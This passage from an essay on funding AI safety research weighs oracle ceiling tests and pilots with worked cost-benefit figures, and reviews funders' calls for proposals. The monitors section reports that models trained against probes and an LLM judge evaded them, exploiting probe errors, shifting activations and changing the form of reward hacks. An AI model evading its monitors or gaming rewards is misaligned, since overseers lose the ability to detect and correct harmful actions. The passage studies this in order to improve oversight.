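Funding at once is worth 0.20 × 60 − 10 = 2. With a ceiling test, the funder pays for the programme only in the 75.6% of cases with a high ceiling, and 19.6% of all cases are successes with a high ceiling. The value is

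0.196 × 60 − 0.756 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.70

The ceiling test pays for itself by reducing spending, not by making any direction more likely to work. Over 1,000 such directions, the funder would avoid 244 programmes and save 2,440. It would also miss 4 successes worth 240 in total and spend 500 on tests, for a net gain of 1,700, or 1.7 per direction.

Running a pilot after each high ceiling avoids another 487 programmes. It also loses about 39 successes, because some good directions fail their pilots, but the savings are about 1.6 times these losses and the cost of the pilots combined. Among directions with a high ceiling, the chance of success is 0.26 before a pilot, 0.58 after a successful one and 0.08 after a failed one.

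With a payoff of 40, a high ceiling alone is a bad basis for funding. A funder who ran ceiling tests and funded every programme that passed would do worse than one who rejected every direction, which has a value of zero. If the funder also ran pilots, the same directions would be worth 2.33 each.

In this example, testing first is worth 3.7 if the ceiling test wrongly rejects 2% of good directions, and 2.9 if it wrongly rejects 10%. Validity checks that reduced the error rate from 10% to 2% would therefore be worth 0.8, more than the test itself costs. If the test wrongly rejected more than 19% of good directions, the funder would do better to fund every programme at once than to test first.

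### When to skip the ceiling test

In the table, running a ceiling test before a pilot adds only 0.06 to the value of running the pilot alone, because the pilot already screens out most directions that will fail.

The advantage may disappear if the ceiling and pilot results are related. A real method can't show a large gain where there is little headroom, so a direction with a low ceiling should usually fail its pilot too. If every failing direction with a low ceiling also fails its pilot, going straight to the pilot is worth 5.88, while running the ceiling test first is still worth 5.46. Running the ceiling test first would then be the better choice only if the pilot cost more than about 2.7.

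The ceiling test is most useful when a real method would take months to build but the true answers are already available. If a team already has a working probe and a training environment to try it in, it may as well run the oracle and the probe together. If the probe then fails in the pilot, the oracle result can help explain why, since a low ceiling suggests a problem with how the probe's output is used and a high one suggests a problem with the probe itself.

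A ceiling test also makes little sense if the programme is cheap. With a payoff of 60 and a programme that costs less than about 3, testing first costs more than it saves compared with funding at once. The test is also pointless if the funder would go ahead whatever the result. After a low ceiling, the chance of success is about 0.016, so a programme costing 10 would still be worth funding if success were worth more than 610. Some funders may value preventing a catastrophe that highly, but they should then check how they estimated the 0.016, because a small error in it could matter more than the test result.

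### Monitors as investments

A monitor's headroom depends on the action set, as it did for the coding agent described earlier. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A perfect monitor that blocks harmful actions automatically prevents all 100. If it only alerts staff, who respond within an hour, and 70 of the harmful actions do their damage before staff respond, it prevents the harm from the other 30.

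However, automatic blocking may not be an option with a real monitor. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, the company would block about 10,000 of them a day and might soon switch the system off. An oracle never raises a false alarm, so a test can give it powers that no company would give a real monitor. The funder should therefore ask for the ceiling to be measured with a response that the company would accept from an imperfect monitor. A higher ceiling measured with a stronger response is useful to know, but the programme should not use it as its target.

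Models also learn to evade monitors used in training, a weakness that the ceiling doesn't reflect. Wong and colleagues tracked this in the runs that used a probe to penalise reward hacking. The model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes. After hacking had become common, the model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores.

The language-model judge had different weaknesses. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and in 29% when the judge was monitoring. Printed test results with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Both features correlated with lower judge accuracy, but only at about −0.03, so neither can explain much of the judge's failure.

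A pilot should also use training runs that did not supply the monitor's training examples, because reusing those runs can make the results look too good. When the team repeated the three runs that had supplied one probe's training examples, the activations showed no average shift away from that probe, but in the seven new runs they shifted by 0.32 on its scale from 0 to 1. That shift was about as large as with a probe trained on unrelated examples, even though the new runs differed mainly in the order of the training data.

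When a monitor is used only on a finished model, no training rewards the model for evading it. The funder should therefore treat training and deployment as separate uses with separate ceilings. A developer who wants to use monitors for both may need two, because training a model against a probe can make the probe useless afterward.

The *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for applicants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invites work on probes that detect bad actions while a model is running, and separately covers methods that steer the model's behaviour. At the time, the funder knew of no case in which probes of this kind had proved useful for realistic oversight. A funder in that position has a stronger reason to fund pilots than to fund more evidence that a perfect monitor would help.

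### Proxy methods as investments

Researchers can measure a proxy method's ceiling only where they know the true target, but people want proxy methods for settings where they don't know it. Even a precise ceiling may therefore not hold where the method would be used.

Anthropic's work on weak-to-strong generalisation shows the difficulty. Its AI agents found a method that closed 97% of the gap in one test but gave no significant improvement in training a production model. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the search took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared a forum and had access to a server that evaluated their results.

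Such a server can score a method against the ceiling only because researchers already have the correct answers, so nobody could build one for a question that no human can answer. The low price therefore applies to finding methods that work where the answers are known, and it is weak evidence of what it would cost to find methods that work elsewhere.

Automated search also makes a successful pilot weaker evidence, because an agent that tries hundreds of methods may find one that suits the pilot by luck. In the worked example, if this raised the share of failing directions that pass the pilot from 20% to 60%, the value of the full procedure would fall from 5.46 to 3.22. The funder would then do better to skip the pilot and fund every direction with a high ceiling. To keep the pilot useful, the funder should hold back a new dataset, preferably from a different field, and allow only one attempt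 at it.

The funder also has to estimate the chance of transfer. Suppose the 0.58 chance of success after a high ceiling and a good pilot applies only to settings with known answers, and the payoff of 60 comes only if the method also works where the answers are unknown. The programme is then worth its cost of 10 only if the chance of transfer is above

10 / (0.583 × 60) ≈ 0.29

Success in several quite different fields would be some evidence of transfer, but the funder could not check the estimate directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related problem for alignment research as a whole. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and models built to misbehave. If they misjudge what the results imply, they can make systematic errors that nobody notices.

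A low ceiling is weaker evidence for proxy methods too. The test questions need known answers, so they are usually easier, and a strong model may do well on them with almost any labels. The headroom could be small on these questions but large on harder ones. Before the funder ends funding, the team should test the hardest questions whose answers experts can still establish, even if that means paying experts to answer a few hundred. If the headroom grows with difficulty, the funder shouldn't rely on the low ceiling.

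### Objections to funding by ceiling

The procedure favours problems with known answers, and some of the most important problems in AI safety may have none. In the example, a direction that the funder can test and pilot is worth 5.46, while an otherwise identical direction that it can only fund or reject is worth 2. This advantage is partly justified, because being able to stop early saves money. But the untestable direction would be worth as much if its payoff were about 77 instead of 60, and funders can easily overlook a difference of that size when one application has data and the other has only arguments.

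A funder should record an untestable direction as "no ceiling available", not as a low ceiling. It could also set aside part of its budget for such directions and judge them against one another. The size of that part should depend on how much of the risk comes from problems without known answers, and researchers disagree about that.

Applicants can also choose a test environment with large headroom. They often have a good scientific reason, since nobody can study a monitor on a model that never misbehaves. But if almost every application has a high ceiling, the test no longer helps the funder choose. In the example, the test costs more than it saves, compared with funding immediately, if more than about 91% of failing directions have high ceilings.

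The funder can choose the environment or ask for a second one that the applicant did not design. It should also insist on a strong baseline, because a weak one inflates the headroom. Open Philanthropy already requires strong baselines for work on probes. Applicants with plenty of labelled examples should compare the probe with the original model fine-tuned as a classifier on the same labels. If labels are scarce, they might compare it with a model that has only been given instructions. The same rule could apply to the baseline in a ceiling test.

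Research often has benefits beyond its stated goal, and these belong in the calculation. The study of monitors in *Steering RL Training* produced open-source code that, according to Manifund, other teams were already using at the time of the funding request. In the example, the main goal has an expected value of only about 1 after a low ceiling, so side benefits would have to be worth about 9 to justify a programme that costs 10.

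At that point the side benefits are the purpose of the grant, and the funder should ask whether it can buy them more cheaply, as it often can. The reusable part of the monitoring study was the training environment, which a team has to build for the ceiling test anyway. Computing for the whole study cost less than $8,000, including $884 for the language-model judge. That excludes salaries, but it is far less than a large research programme costs.

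The hardest objection is that some methods work only in combination. Open Philanthropy points out that a probe can be worse than the baseline and still be useful if the two together beat the baseline alone. A funder would reject such a probe if the pilot tested it by itself. The pilot should therefore add the new method to the best existing system and measure the improvement.

However, a combination of monitors is still a monitor. If a perfect monitor barely helps under a given response to its flags, and the test is sound, then five imperfect monitors with the same response shouldn't help much either. The objection is stronger when the methods do different things, as with a monitor and a better way to respond to its flags. In that case, the team should run a factorial experiment, and if only the pair has enough headroom, the funder should treat it as one project.

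### What funders currently require

Two large funders of AI safety research appear not to have required an oracle ceiling test in their most recent major calls for technical proposals. Both choose projects in several stages, but they mostly decide on a full grant before seeing any new experimental results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with backing from other governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver. An applicant could use a ceiling test as evidence of feasibility, but the guidance doesn't require one.

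Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, including up to 500 words on the problem and their approach. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks developing a full proposal with an assigned expert. Successful teams normally receive monthly payments in arrears if they report on their milestones. These reports let UK AISI check progress, but this arrangement does not make a second grant depend on the result of a first experiment.

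UK AISI received more than 800 applications to the programme, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the total as over £27 million. If all 101 shortlisted teams had spent as much on computing as the 2025 monitoring study did, the cost would have been about $800,000. Many of the proposals probably had no component that an oracle could replace, so the cost of testing would have been lower, though staff time would have added to it.

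Four weeks may be enough to run a ceiling test if the environment already exists. The training runs in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours each on four high-end GPUs. Building a new environment would take longer and might need a separate small grant. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the institute funds directly, a length that would suit a ceiling test followed by a pilot.

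UK AISI came closer to staged funding in another programme, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, when it announced about 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants with an invitation to bid later for more substantial work. A funder could add a ceiling test to this structure by paying for the oracle and a pilot in the first round and making the results part of the second application. The Alignment Project is closed to applications, and UK AISI considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

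Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million over five months in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), usually in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, then further details if the funder wanted to investigate. The call also covered small expenses such as computing, and the funder expected to decide on some of those requests quickly. A team could have used a small grant to run a ceiling test, but the call did not require one for larger grants.

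Some parts of the call did resemble staged funding. The funder expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, which it called "moonshots". These grants would pay for developing a full proposal and, in rare cases, a small pilot. Applicants for two kinds of work on making models' reasoning easier to follow had to state separately how much computing they might need to learn whether a technique worked at all and to compare it with existing methods. A funder could use those two figures to pay for the first experiment and hold back the rest.

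Schmidt Sciences, another funder, also divides its grants into tiers, but by size. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects lasting one to three years. The listing does not make a larger grant depend on the results of a smaller one.
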